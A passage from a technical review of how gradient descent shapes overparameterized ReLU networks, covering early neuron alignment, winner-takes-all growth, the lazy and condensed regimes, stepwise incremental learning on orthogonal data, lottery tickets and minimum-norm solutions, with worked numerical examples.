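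Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, prove that this kind of growth can occur without producing any sparsity in the neurons' norms. They train both layers on a linear function of Gaussian inputs, using one example per step and no penalty. Two neurons are enough to represent the function, one pointing in the direction in which it increases and one pointing the opposite way. With four or more neurons, there are infinitely many other exact solutions, including some in which neurons point elsewhere. If the initial weights are small enough, SGD first turns every neuron close to one of the two directions and then fits the function.

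With Gaussian inputs, the average that defines g_j is the same whatever direction a neuron points in, so all neurons grow at the same rate and the fit is spread across them. Each neuron's final share is proportional to the square of the term in brackets in the growth formula above, and the logistic phase barely changes it. Under the paper's assumptions about the initial weights, the largest and smallest neurons in a group can differ by a factor of at most about 44. In high dimensions, random starting directions are nearly perpendicular to the target, and the factor is usually below 2. A network of 1,000 neurons would therefore have an effective width of 2, but nearly all of its neurons would be similar in size.

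Experiments with deeper networks give similar results. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), several neurons in each layer of a ReLU network have non-zero weights early in training, although a single neuron could produce the layer's output. When the activation is a higher power of the ReLU, usually only a few neurons have non-zero weights.

The power of the activation affects whether small differences between neurons widen. With an ordinary ReLU, a neuron's norm r grows at a rate proportional to r, so a neuron that starts 10% larger than another stays 10% larger. With a squared ReLU, the rate is proportional to r², and the larger neuron's norm would reach infinity by the time the other's had grown elevenfold. In practice the error disappears before then, but the gap is already large. Because growth under an ordinary ReLU doesn't widen the relative gap in this way,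 some other difference between neurons must produce the few large ones.

A neuron can outgrow the rest because its incoming and outgoing weights are balanced differently. *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) trains eight neurons, which start with the same direction and the same magnitude of 1/8, on a target that a single neuron can represent. If they all have the same imbalance D = a² − ‖w‖², where a is the outgoing weight and w is the vector of incoming weights, they remain identical and each ends up with an eighth of the target. If one neuron instead starts with a large outgoing weight and small incoming weights (D = 32), and the other seven start with the reverse (D = −32), the first neuron learns the whole target and the magnitudes of the other seven go to zero.

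Because dw_j/dt = a_j g_j, a neuron turns at a speed proportional to |a_j|/‖w_j‖. At the start, this ratio is about 65,000 times larger for the first neuron than for the others, so the first neuron reaches the target direction almost at once and removes most of the error before the others have turned. The others still point in the wrong direction, where any output would be an error, so gradient flow reduces their outgoing weights to zero. Their incoming norms stay at about √32, or 5.7, because gradient flow conserves D.

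Wang proves this winner-takes-all result for gradient flow with Gaussian inputs, an initial angle of at most 60° and an imbalance above a threshold. The sufficient threshold in the proof rises with the number of neurons. Ordinary initialisation doesn't favour one neuron in this way, so the result doesn't show that one neuron usually wins.

### The race in an image classifier

Pinson's study is the most direct test of these ideas on images. She describes three principles, the first of which is the mutual alignment described above. Her networks have two outputs, one for each class, so each neuron has two outgoing weights. These change to raise one output and lower the other, depending on which class contributes more to the neuron's input. The incoming weights at first turn towards the difference between the summed examples of the two classes, counting only the examples on which the neuron fires.

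The second principle, unlocking, is that a neuron begins to grow appreciably before it is fully aligned, because of the cosine in the growth law. Earlier work treated turning and growing as separate stages. The third principle, racing, is that neurons that approach a shared direction early grow first and reduce the error, which leaves the others with smaller gradients.

Pinson derives the growth law by assuming small initial weights, a fixed set of active examples and an angle that changes slowly compared with the norm. She concludes that the gap between a well-aligned and a poorly aligned neuron widens exponentially. (The law in her main text has half the exponent given above, but her derivation leads to the full one.) The assumption about the angle is the weak point, because in the exact solution the angle closes just as the neuron starts to grow.

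Her experiments use CIFAR-10 images in greyscale, with aeroplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. The network has 250 hidden neurons and 1,024 inputs. She trained it by SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, and without reported weight decay, in three settings:

| Training images | Batch size | Initial weights | Exponential growth | Merging aligned neurons |
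|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4 | Smallest | Clear | Leaves 150, loss rises 0.1% |
| 200 | 4 | Standard deviation 0.01 | Less clear | Harms the fit |
| 2,000 | 32 | Standard deviation 0.01 | Least clear | Harms the fit |

In the first setting, the loss stays on a plateau while the neurons align. At step 500, just before the loss falls, neuron magnitude rises steeply as the cosine of the neuron's angle approaches 1. The cosines at that step predict very well which neurons will be largest at the end of training, and even the cosines at initialisation are fairly good predictors. In the other two settings, early cosines are weaker but still useful predictors.

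The steep curve is weaker evidence for her growth law than it looks. While a neuron fires on the same examples, the part of w_j perpendicular to g_j is constant, so ‖w_j‖ is proportional to 1/sin φ_j. The norm therefore has to rise steeply as cos φ_j approaches 1, and the plot would look much the same even if all the neurons had the same g and their final sizes differed little.

The link between initial angle and final size is more informative, and the exact solution may explain why it is so strong here. Pinson draws all the weights from the same distribution, and each neuron has 1,024 incoming weights but only two outgoing ones, so its incoming norm starts more than 20 times as large as its outgoing norm. This makes the first term in the brackets of the growth formula nearly vanish, so the final magnitude depends roughly on the square of the initial cosine. Two neurons with initial cosines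 of 0.3 and 0.1 would end with magnitudes that differ by a factor of about six. If each neuron's incoming and outgoing norms started equal, the factor would be only 1.4.

The reduction in size is modest. Even in the most favourable setting, the merged network keeps 60% of its neurons for a task with 200 images and two classes. The parity networks of Merrill and colleagues, trained with weight decay, kept fewer than 1% of theirs. Pinson did not delete the low-norm neurons to test whether the network needed them.

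The losing neurons stay near their initial size. Racing explains why they stop growing, but it doesn't push them towards zero. They look small only because the winners have grown much larger, so the contrast fades when the initial weights are larger.

Pinson also expects harder tasks to produce less sparsity, because they require more directions and so fewer neurons compete for each one. Her third setting is consistent with this. It used ten times as many images, and the differences between neurons were less pronounced, but the batch size changed too. She describes that network as underparameterised, with fewer parameters than examples, but with 250 neurons and 1,024 inputs it has about 257,000 parameters for 2,000 examples.

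### Winning neurons and lottery tickets

The race is relevant to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed in 2019. They trained a network, removed the smallest weights and reset the rest to their initial values. The resulting subnetwork could be trained alone to about the same accuracy as the full network, but it did worse when it started from new random values. They called such a subnetwork a winning ticket, because it seemed to owe its success to lucky initial weights. The hypothesis is that such subnetworks already exist before training, and Malach and colleagues proved it in 2020. Frankle and Carbin also made a separate conjecture, that gradient descent selects these subnetworks when it trains the full network. Pinson presents the race as the mechanism behind this selection.

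On Pinson's account, a winning neuron is lucky because it starts near a direction that the task needs. This fits several earlier findings. Researchers can identify winning tickets early in training, when neurons have already done most of their turning. The signs of the initial weights matter more than their exact values, and signs largely determine a neuron's direction. Tickets found on one dataset often work on similar datasets, which probably share some directions.

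*Feature Purification* (2020), an earlier study of training against deliberately altered inputs, also connects the two ideas. It proves that gradient descent can pick out useful features from the random initial weights while accuracy is still around 50%, and calls this process "lottery ticket winning".

The connection has limits. Frankle and Carbin removed individual weights, not whole neurons, and a neuron that outgrows the others may still contain many weights that could be removed. When Liu and colleagues removed larger structures in 2019, they found that the smaller network did at least as well when trained from new random weights as when fine-tuned from its inherited weights. For these networks, the starting values of the surviving parts had no special importance.

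Wang notes that the two findings needn't conflict, because a network with new initial weights may learn the same task in a different way. If any sufficiently wide set of random neurons includes some that start near each useful direction, a network with new random weights will usually contain other neurons that can grow large. A race can therefore determine which neurons grow large in one run, even if those neurons are replaceable. Pinson did not test this connection directly by resetting her winning neurons and retraining them on their own.

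Predictions made early in training can also be wrong. Some groups of neurons start growing late because their examples produce a short g, so pruning by size at an early step could remove neurons that the network will need. And once the loss begins to fall, the remaining errors define new target directions, and a neuron that others were outgrowing may be closer to these.

### Larger initial weights

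All of this depends on neurons growing far beyond their initial size. In the lazy regime, which large initial weights produce, they hardly move.

In a network of m neurons with weights of size about 1, the output is divided by √m so that the neurons' random contributions add up to about 1. If every neuron moves by a small amount δ in a helpful direction, each changes the output by about δ/√m, and all m together change it by about √m·δ. If training also has to change the output by about 1, each neuron needs to move by only about 1/√m, which is 10% of its typical size at a width of 100, 1% at 10,000 and 0.1% at a million.

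Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020) prove in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit* that, for this scaling, the total movement of the weights relative to their initial size is at most a constant times (log m)/√m. Apart from the logarithm, this matches the rough calculation.

In the lazy regime, the distribution of neuron magnitudes is therefore almost the same after training as before. If the outgoing weights are Gaussian and the inputs have many dimensions, the participation ratio starts at about 64% of the width and stays there. About 6% of the neurons have magnitudes below a tenth of the mean, but they were that small before training.

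Luo and colleagues map where this regime ends as the width goes to infinity. They draw the outgoing weights with standard deviation β₁ and the incoming weights with standard deviation β₂, and divide the output by α. Two combinations determine the behaviour:

κ = β₁β₂/α and κ′ = β₁/β₂.

κ sets the size of a typical neuron's contribution, and κ′ compares the two layers. The coordinates of the phase diagram, γ and γ′, describe how quickly κ and κ′ shrink as the width m grows, with κ scaling roughly as m^(−γ) and κ′ as m^(−γ′).

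The boundary depends on whether the network can fit the data without changing its incoming weights much. Together, all m neurons can produce an output of about mκ. If γ is below 1, this output grows with width, so small changes are enough. If γ is above 1, the output shrinks with width, and some weights have to grow. Growth in the outgoing weights alone may be enough if they start much smaller than the incoming ones, which requires γ′ > γ − 1.

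When γ < 1 or γ′ > γ − 1, the incoming weights barely move relative to their initial size. Luo and colleagues call this the linear regime. When γ > 1 and γ′ < γ − 1, which they call the condensed regime, the relative movement goes to infinity as width grows. The boundary between the two is a critical regime, where the weights move by an amount comparable to their initial size. Luo and colleagues prove both limits for general datasets, but their proof for the condensed regime assumes that training succeeds.

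The diagram also shows where common ways of choosing the initial weights fall:

| Initialisation | γ | γ′ | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun and He (common defaults) | ½ | ½ | Linear |
| Neural tangent kernel scaling (α = √m) | ½ | 0 | Linear |
| Xavier (another common default) | 1 | 0 | Critical |
| Mean-field scaling (α = m) | 1 | 0 | Critical |

None of these is in the condensed regime, so strong early alignment in very wide two-layer networks requires initial weights that shrink faster with width than the usual choices. However, real networks have finite width, and the diagram shows only how behaviour changes as width increases.

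In the part of the linear regime where γ is at least 1 and the outgoing weights start very small, neuron magnitudes can change substantially even though the incoming weights do not. By the first gradient equation, when w_j is nearly fixed, the total change in a_j is a weighted sum of max(0, w_j·x_i) over the examples, with the same coefficients for every neuron. Neurons with similar directions therefore change by similar amounts, so the growth spreads across all of them instead of concentrating in a few.

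Luo and colleagues fitted four points with a network of 1,000 neurons. At γ = 0.5, training barely changed the neurons' magnitudes or directions. At γ = 1.75, the neurons with appreciable magnitude gathered in a few directions. Across widths from 1,000 to 40,000, the team found the boundary between these two behaviours near the predicted lines, and they obtained a similar diagram for MNIST. The theorems cover only how far the weights move, so the evidence for condensation is experimental. Luo and colleagues do not count how many neurons remain small.

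Large initial weights prevent early alignment, but sparsity can still develop later in training. In the weight-decay experiments of Xu and colleagues, neurons still pointed in many directions just after the network had fitted the data, but by epoch 80,000 those with appreciable magnitude had formed narrow groups.

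## How many neurons grow when training starts from tiny weights?

If the initial weights are small enough, neurons grow in separate steps. The loss first stays on a plateau while every neuron is near zero. One neuron, or a group that shares a direction, then reaches a noticeable size, and the loss drops quickly. The next neuron or group grows during a new plateau. During each plateau, the weights are near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics, or incremental learning. If the network fits the data after only a few steps, most neurons are still near zero when training ends.

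The first saddle point is the origin, where all the weights are zero. Small neurons grow exponentially, so a neuron with initial norm α leaves the origin after a time proportional to log(1/α). The plateaus therefore lengthen only logarithmically as the initial weights shrink.

The number of steps depends on the data, and the most complete proofs cover orthogonal inputs, meaning x_i·x_k = 0 for any two different examples. This is a strong restriction because it requires at least as many input dimensions as examples. We also assume every input has length 1, so the inputs are orthonormal.

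### Four orthogonal points

Suppose there are four orthonormal inputs, all with the label 1. One neuron can fit them all if its incoming weights w point along x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄, a vector of length 2. If the neuron is balanced, its output weight a equals ‖w‖ = √2, so its magnitude a‖w‖ is 2. Fitting each input with a separate neuron takes four neurons of magnitude 1, or 4 in total. Two neurons that fit two inputs each have a total magnitude of about 2.8.

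In any network that fits these points, the magnitudes add up to at least 2. The network's four outputs must add up to 4, and for any w, the four values max(0, w·x_i) add up to at most 2‖w‖ by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

Whether gradient flow finds the single direction depends on where the neurons start. With orthonormal inputs and a squared-error loss, the gradient formula for w_j gives

d(w_j·x_i)/dt = (1/n)(y_i − f(x_i)) a_j if neuron j fires on example i, and 0 if it does not.

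A neuron that does not fire on an example at the start will never fire on it. If it does fire, and its outgoing weight has the same sign as the label, its response to that example grows until the network fits the label. If the signs differ, the response shrinks and the neuron stops firing.

In the four-point case, a neuron with a positive outgoing weight that fires on k of the points turns towards their sum. The vector g_j, which sets its growth rate, has length √k/4, which is 0.5 for a neuron that fires on all four points and 0.43 for one that fires on three. By the time the faster neuron's norm has grown from α to about 1, the slower one's has reached only about α^0.13. The slower neuron ends with a magnitude (its norm squared) of about 0.025 if α is 10⁻⁶, and about 10⁻⁸ if α is 10⁻³⁰.

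The probability that a randomly initialised neuron has a positive outgoing weight and fires on all four points is 1/32. A network of 1,000 neurons would have about 31 of these. They would share the total magnitude of 2, at about 0.06 each, while the other 969 or so stayed near zero. The network would have an effective width of 1 and norm sparsity, although no single neuron would dominate.

### One group for each sign of label

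Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2022), in *Gradient flow dynamics of shallow ReLU networks for square loss*, proved that this happens for any number of orthonormal inputs, under some assumptions. At the start of training, at least one neuron with a positive outgoing weight must fire on all the examples with positive labels, and at least one with a negative outgoing weight must fire on all those with negative labels. The theorem also assumes that the initial weights are balanced, that no label is zero, and that the sum of squared labels differs between the positive and negative examples.

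Under these conditions, gradient flow reaches zero loss once the initial scale is below a threshold that depends on the data and the width. As the scale goes to zero, the final weights approach a solution with the smallest squared norm of any that fit the data. For a balanced network, half the squared norm equals the total magnitude, so this solution also has the smallest total magnitude:

√(sum of y_i² over positive labels) + √(sum of y_i² over negative labels).

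Four positive labels of 1 give √4 = 2, as above.

The proof covers two drops in the loss. While all the neurons are still tiny, those that fire on every positive example align with the label-weighted sum of the positive examples, and those that fire on every negative example align with the corresponding sum for the negative examples. If the positive labels have the larger sum of squares, the positive group grows first, and its total magnitude follows the logistic law derived earlier. The loss then plateaus near a second saddle point, where the network fits the positive labels and outputs almost zero on the negative examples. The negative group grows after this plateau. Neurons outside the two groups stay small throughout, so the proof establishes norm sparsity as well as condensation.

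Boursier and colleagues illustrate the two drops with 60 neurons and two data points, x = −0.5 with label −1 and x = 2 with label 1. With a constant second coordinate of 1 for the bias, the two inputs are orthogonal. The vector g is twice as long for the positive point, so its group should need half as much time to grow. In the experiment, the network left the first saddle point after about 5,000 steps and the second after about 11,000. It finished with the function

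0.2 max(0, 2x + 1) − 0.8 max(0, 1 − 0.5x),

which has two bends, one at each data point.

The bent function needs neurons whose magnitudes add up to only about 1.34. A straight line also fits the two points, but a ReLU network needs two opposite neurons to compute a straight line everywhere, and for this line their magnitudes add up to 2.

The assumption about the initial neurons is hard to meet on larger datasets. The chance that a random neuron has a positive outgoing weight and fires on all of 20 positive examples is about one in two million, so the width has to grow exponentially with the number of examples. Boursier and colleagues point out that the assumption is both necessary and sufficient for reaching the smallest norm. The threshold for the initial scale also shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. With somewhat larger initial weights, the networks in their experiments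 still seemed to reach a minimum-norm solution, but the two groups of neurons grew at overlapping times and the middle plateau disappeared.

### Narrower networks add neurons one at a time

In a narrower network, there may be no neuron that fires on all the positive examples, so several neurons have to divide them up. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, work out which neurons grow, in what order and when. They call their result the first rigorous proof of incremental learning in ReLU networks.

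Every neuron starts balanced, with norm α. Write its norm at a later time as α^q, so that q starts at 1 and reaches 0 when the neuron has grown to an ordinary size. If we measure time in units of log(1/α), q falls at a rate equal to the length of g_j. In the limit of tiny α, training then reduces to a short algorithm that needs only the data and the initial weights:

1. For each neuron, list the examples on which it fires at the start and whose labels have the same sign as its outgoing weight.
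2. Compute g_j from the examples on its list that the network has not yet fitted.
3. Find the neuron whose q will reach zero first, which is the one with the smallest q/‖g_j‖.
4. Let this neuron jump to its final size, at which it fits all the remaining examples on its list. Its magnitude is then the square root of the sum of their squared labels.
5. Cross those examples off every list, keep the other neurons' current values of q, and return to step 2 until no examples remain.

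This example uses the same four points, but only two neurons with positive outgoing weights. Neuron A fires on points 1, 2 and 3, and neuron B fires on points 3 and 4.

| Time, in units of log(1/α) | q for A | q for B | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Both neurons are tiny |
| 2.31 | 0 | 0.18 | A fits points 1, 2 and 3, with magnitude 1.73 |
| 3.04 | 0 | 0 | B fits point 4, with magnitude 1 |

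Once A has fitted point 3, that point no longer contributes to B's growth. B turns towards point 4 and grows more slowly, with a g of length 0.25 instead of 0.35. But it keeps the growth from the first plateau, so the second plateau is much shorter. The total magnitude is 2.73, which is 37% above the minimum of 2.

Town and colleagues prove that, as α goes to zero, the weights follow this sequence of jumps at all times except the moments when the jumps occur. The proof has to account for the possibility that a growing neuron still fires slightly on examples the network has already fitted, which could raise the loss on them. It also has to account for the earlier growth of every small neuron, which affects what happens later.

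The theorem requires every example to have at least one neuron that fires on it and whose outgoing weight has the same sign as its label. A random neuron meets both conditions for a given example a quarter of the time, so the chance that some example has no such neuron is at most n(3/4)^m, where n is the number of examples and m is the number of neurons. For 1,000 examples, 41 neurons bring this below 1%, and for a million examples, 65 are enough. A width of order log n is therefore enough to fit the data. Dana and colleagues had already shown this in 2025, but they did not describe which solution training finds.

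The theorem also assumes that no two neurons have the same list, which is very likely when the width is far below 2^(n/2). In wider networks, Town and colleagues expect neurons with the same list to grow together, as the 31 neurons do in the four-point example.

#### How many neurons the algorithm uses

A random neuron fires on about half the examples, so each new neuron fits roughly half of the remaining labels of its sign. If there are n labels of one sign, few are left to fit after about log₂ n neurons have grown. With 1,000 positive labels, this suggests around ten large neurons. If the network has 1,000 neurons, nearly all of the others stay near zero.

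The same halving gives a rough estimate of the total magnitude. If all n labels are 1, the first neuron needs a magnitude of about √(n/2), the second √(n/4), the third √(n/8) and so on, for a total of about 2.4√n. With 64 examples, that is about 19. A single neuron that fired on every example would need √n, or 8, while n separate neurons would need a total of n, or 64.

Town and colleagues prove a bound with the same scaling. With high probability, half the squared norm is at most

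5(√n₊ + √n₋) max|y_i|,

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of positive and negative labels. The final network is therefore within a constant factor of the minimum norm if the labels have comparable sizes. A 2025 proof that they cite shows that it generally doesn't reach the minimum itself while the width is below about 2^n.

The guarantee applies only to extremely large datasets. It requires log m to be much smaller than n̄^(1/8)/log n̄, where n̄ is the smaller of n₊ and n₋. This ratio is about 0.4 when n̄ is a million. For datasets of ordinary size, the experiments are better evidence. Town and colleagues trained networks with random labels and widths that grew as log n, and the squared norm grew in proportion to √n and stayed at a constant multiple of the minimum.

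They also varied the width for a fixed set of 32 examples. As the network got wider, the squared norm approached the minimum when the initial weights were about 10⁻³⁰, but kept increasing with PyTorch's default initial weights.

#### Tracking six neurons

In one experiment, Town and colleagues tracked the norm of each of six neurons while training them on 64 orthonormal points with positive labels. Each neuron started with a norm of e^(−500), or about 10⁻²¹⁷, which is too small for ordinary computer arithmetic, so they stored the logarithm of the scale separately. They used full-batch gradient descent and did not mention weight decay.

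The loss dropped suddenly each time the network fitted a new set of points, and the algorithm predicted when these drops would happen. Plotted on a logarithmic scale, each neuron's norm followed straight segments. A neuron stopped growing once it fitted its points, while the others kept growing, but more slowly if they had been firing on some of the same points.

The first drop came after about 507,000 steps. The growth law predicts a similar number, about 570,000, for a neuron that fires on half the points and grows from e^(−500) at a learning rate of 0.01. Just before the drop, one neuron had a substantial norm and the other five were still much smaller.

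This experiment is one of the few that record the norms of individual neurons in training without a penalty, and it shows neurons growing at clearly separate times. But a network of six neurons can leave few of them small and still fit the data. If each neuron fires on half the points, five neurons would on average leave two of the 64 points unfitted. The experiment confirms the order and timing of growth, but the evidence that a wide network leaves most of its neurons small comes from the theorem.

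### Stepwise growth in deeper networks

Nobody has proved saddle-to-saddle dynamics for a whole training run of a deep nonlinear network. Akshay Kumar and Jarvis Haupt have studied parts of it in several papers, including *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*. They focus on sparse saddle points, where some hidden neurons have zero incoming and outgoing weights and the rest fit the data as well as they can locally.

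Their main theorem describes training that starts very close to such a point. The active neurons barely move, while the tiny weights stay tiny but settle into a direction that correlates with the remaining error. This resembles early alignment near the origin, with the remaining error in place of the labels. The theorem requires a smoother activation than the ReLU, such as its fourth power, so the evidence for ReLU networks is experimental.

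In one such experiment, Kumar and Haupt trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, starting near a saddle point where only one neuron in each layer was active. As happens early in training, several neurons in the first layer grew in almost exactly the same direction. After the loss dropped to a new plateau, the neurons that had been inactive before the drop were still inactive. The network therefore gained more than one neuron in this step, but only one direction.

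Neuron pursuit turns this pattern into a training algorithm. It starts with one neuron in each hidden layer and trains that small network until the loss stops falling. It then searches every hidden layer for the new neuron whose effect on the output correlates best with the remaining error. It adds the best candidate with very small weights, trains the whole network again and repeats. In one example with 20 binary inputs and 500 training samples, the target was

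max(0, max(0, 2x₁ + x₃) − max(0, x₃ − x₂)).

The algorithm recovered this function in two rounds. The first round picked out the three relevant inputs, and the second added the missing neuron to the first hidden layer.

If gradient descent from small weights did the same thing as neuron pursuit, the two methods should perform alike. Kumar and Haupt compared them on functions of 50 inputs, using 50 neurons per layer for gradient descent. Neuron pursuit needed fewer training samples when the target had two neurons in the first layer and one in the second, but gradient descent did better when the target had six in the first and three in the second.

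Gradient flow and neuron pursuit provably differ in a simpler model, the diagonal linear network, where each input passes through its own pair of multiplied weights. As the initial weights go to zero, gradient flow finds the solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Neuron pursuit becomes orthogonal matching pursuit, a classical method that adds one variable at a time and can give a different answer. Kumar and Haupt suspect that the methods differ because of how they leave a saddle point. In gradient descent, the inactive neurons already have directions from earlier training, whereas neuron pursuit searches from new random directions. The orthogonal case shows how much this history can matter, since neuron B in the example above was already most of the way to its final size when its turn came.

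Neuron pursuit can learn these functions by adding neurons one at a time. But it keeps the network small by design, so its success doesn't show that gradient descent uses as few neurons.

### When alignment leaves too few directions

Early alignment reduces the number of directions in the network and sometimes removes ones needed to fit the data. Boursier and Flammarion (2025), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, prove this with three data points. Their theorem covers a range of positions and labels, including x = −0.9, 0 and 0.9 with labels 1, 0.1 and 1.

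Two neurons can fit these points exactly:

max(0, 0.05 − 1.056x) + max(0, 0.05 + 1.056x).

But if training starts from small enough weights, gradient flow ends at the least-squares line, which is flat here, with an output of 0.7 at all three points. The loss, which is half the mean squared error, falls from 0.335 to 0.09 and stays there. This happens at every width, even in the limit of infinitely many neurons.

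This happens because the dot product of any two inputs is positive. With the constant coordinate for the bias, the inputs are (−0.9, 1), (0, 1) and (0.9, 1). If a neuron with a positive outgoing weight fires only on the left-hand point, it turns towards that point and starts firing on the other two as well. All neurons with positive outgoing weights that fire on at least one point therefore end up firing on all three and pointing in the same direction. Since they all fire on every point, together they can only produce a straight line on this data.

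The flat line is 0.3 too low at each end and 0.6 too high in the middle. A neuron with a positive outgoing weight could reduce the error if it fired at only one end, but no such neuron is left. Neurons with negative outgoing weights cannot reduce it either. Because the ReLU is convex, a neuron's average activation at the two ends is at least as large as its activation in the middle. A negative neuron would therefore lower the ends, on average, by at least as much as the middle, so the loss would not fall.

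The network ends up with an effective width of 1, but it doesn't have strong norm sparsity. If the initial directions are uniform, about 73% of neurons fire on at least one of the three points, and half of those have positive outgoing weights, so about 37% of the network grows together. With orthogonal inputs, neurons that fire on different examples keep different directions and growth rates, so far fewer of them become large.

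#### When this failure occurs

Earlier theorems by Chizat and Bach (2018) and Wojtowytsch (2020) show that infinitely wide networks can reach zero loss. The argument relies on the neurons continuing to cover every direction, so that some neuron can always reduce the remaining error, and it requires a smooth activation or infinitely many data points. The three-point example doesn't contradict these theorems because it uses a ReLU and a finite dataset.

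The failure also depends on how the weights are initialised. Boursier and Flammarion scale them by 1/√m and require the overall scale to be below a threshold that depends on the data but not on the width. Each outgoing weight must start at least as large in absolute value as the norm of the neuron's incoming weights, which prevents it from changing sign. If some outgoing weights start smaller, they can change sign during alignment, and the network then keeps enough directions to fit the three points.

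Replacing the ReLU with a leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs, also avoids the problem on this dataset. In a very wide network, some neurons then turn so slowly that they still point in useful directions when the others have finished aligning. But the failure returns if the threshold for the initial scale can shrink with width.

Neither change works in every case. Boursier and Flammarion describe another dataset that requires eight neurons, on which training stopped at a network equivalent to one with five neurons, even though the two layers started unbalanced. This network seemed to be the best fit possible with five neurons. They suggest that such solutions might still predict new data well, because they are simple.

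Training can stop at a point that isn't a local minimum. If the initial weights are exactly balanced, some neurons can end with all their incoming and outgoing weights at zero, where a small change to those weights in the right direction would lower the loss further. If every neuron's outgoing weight starts strictly larger in magnitude than the norm of its incoming weights, training ends at a local minimum.

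### Data that are not orthogonal

In 2022, Boursier and colleagues expected their minimum-norm result to hold beyond orthogonal inputs, apart from some degenerate cases. The three-point example shows that, on a whole range of datasets, training can fail to fit the data and so miss the minimum-norm network that fits it. No known general test predicts whether alignment will leave enough directions to fit the data.

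Part of the theory extends to general data. Boursier and Flammarion prove that early alignment occurs when the initial weights are small but finite, not only in the limit of zero, provided that the function guiding the neurons' rotation has no saddle points. Each pattern of examples on which a neuron can fire has at most one target direction, and for n examples in d dimensions the number of patterns is at most of order n^d. That bound is far too large to explain sparsity, but the datasets analysed completely so far have only one, two or four directions. Boursier and Flammarion conjecture that, for typical structured data with few dimensions, the number of directions doesn't increase with the number of examples. If so, small initial weights would often leave too few directions to fit a large dataset exactly.

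Training is harder to analyse after alignment. With orthogonal inputs, a neuron keeps its direction once it has grown, so the proofs can treat turning and growing separately. With other inputs, large neurons continue to turn as they fit the data, which changes the remaining error for the other neurons. Boursier and colleagues extend their proof to nearly orthogonal inputs, but only if the dot products between inputs are about as small as the initial weights. On random high-dimensional data, they still observed an intermediate plateau and a final network close to a two-neuron network.

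Town and colleagues suggest weakly correlated inputs and clusters with orthogonal centres as the next cases to prove. Even for orthogonal inputs, nobody yet knows how quickly the norm approaches its minimum as the network gets wider, because their proof allows for every order in which the neurons could grow.

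## Does gradient descent find the network of smallest total norm?

With orthogonal inputs and enough neurons, gradient flow from tiny weights ends at a network with the smallest squared norm of any that fits the data. This doesn't hold for all data. In regression, training without a norm penalty often ends at a network with a larger norm, and in classification it approaches a smallest-norm network only in some problems, and very slowly. A general result would let us predict the outcome of training from the properties of smallest-norm networks, whose neurons need only a few directions, without following training step by step.

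### From squared weights to a sum of magnitudes

By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, a neuron's magnitude is the smallest value that half its squared norm can take when we rescale its two layers. If we choose the best scaling for every neuron and add up, we get

minimum of ½ Σ_j (a_j² + ‖w_j‖²) = Σ_j |a_j|·‖w_j‖.

Minimising the sum of squared weights is therefore the same as minimising the sum of neuron magnitudes. If u_j is the unit vector in the direction of w_j, and c_j = a_j‖w_j‖ is the magnitude with the sign of the outgoing weight, then the network is Σ_j c_j max(0, u_j·x) and the sum of magnitudes is Σ_j |c_j|. This sum is the l1 norm of the coefficients, and its smallest value for a given function is the variation norm.

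Unlike a penalty on squared coefficients, an l1 penalty tends to set coefficients to exactly zero. Suppose c₁ + 2c₂ has to equal 2. The sum of squares is smallest at c₁ = 0.4 and c₂ = 0.8, but the sum of absolute values is smallest at c₁ = 0 and c₂ = 1. Raising c₁ slightly from zero adds almost nothing to the sum of squares and allows a smaller c₂, so the sum falls. The sum of absolute values rises instead, because each unit added to c₁ reduces c₂ by only half a unit.

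The network's norm is computed from the squared weights, not the squared coefficients c_j. The squared weights of a balanced neuron of magnitude 0.01 sum to 0.02, and halving the neuron's magnitude halves that sum.

### How many directions a smallest-norm network needs

Suppose a smallest-norm network fits n examples using n + 1 neurons with different directions. Each neuron produces a list of n outputs, one for each example, and any n + 1 lists of n numbers are linearly dependent. We can therefore raise some coefficients and lower others without changing the network's output on any example. As long as no coefficient changes sign, the total norm changes at a constant rate. This rate must be zero, because otherwise changing the coefficients in one direction or the other would reduce the norm. So we can continue until one coefficient reaches zero, then remove that neuron. Repeating this leaves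 at most n neurons.

This shows that some smallest-norm network has at most n neurons, however wide the original was. De Dios and Bruna (2020), in *On Sparsity in Overparametrised Shallow ReLU Networks*, prove the stronger result that the neurons of every smallest-norm network point in a finite number of directions. They divide the possible incoming weights into cells, grouping neurons that fire on the same examples. Within a cell, the ReLU acts linearly on the examples, so two neurons whose outgoing weights have the same sign can be replaced by one whose weight vector is the sum of theirs.

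For example, suppose two neurons with outgoing weights of 1 have incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both fire on exactly the same examples. One neuron with incoming weights (1, 1) gives the same outputs on those examples. It has a magnitude of 1.41, while the original pair had a total of 2. The merged neuron is always cheaper unless the two already pointed the same way, so a smallest-norm network has at most one direction per cell. (If the signs differ, de Dios and Bruna first transfer weight from one neuron to the other.)

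Any two smallest-norm networks that use the same cell also have the same direction there. Only the coefficients can differ. If we knew the directions, we could find the coefficients by solving a linear program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints. De Dios and Bruna leave open when its solution also uses the fewest possible neurons. Their results also apply when the network minimises a loss plus a penalty instead of fitting the data exactly.

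These limits are loose. The number of cells grows roughly as n^d for inputs with d dimensions, which is about 10³⁰ for 1,000 examples in ten dimensions. The limit of n neurons is far smaller, but for the parity networks of Merrill and colleagues, which had 1,000 neurons and 1,000 examples, it equals the size of the whole network. The final subnetwork had six or eight neurons.

### Why the bias matters

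The results are sharper when the input is a single number. A neuron a max(0, wx + b) then bends the function at τ = −b/w and changes its slope by |aw|. Its magnitude, including the bias, is

|a|√(w² + b²) = |aw|√(1 + τ²).

The penalty for a bend at τ is therefore the size of its change in slope times √(1 + τ²), which grows as the bend moves away from zero. If the penalty leaves out the bias, as weight decay often does, it is just the size of the change in slope.

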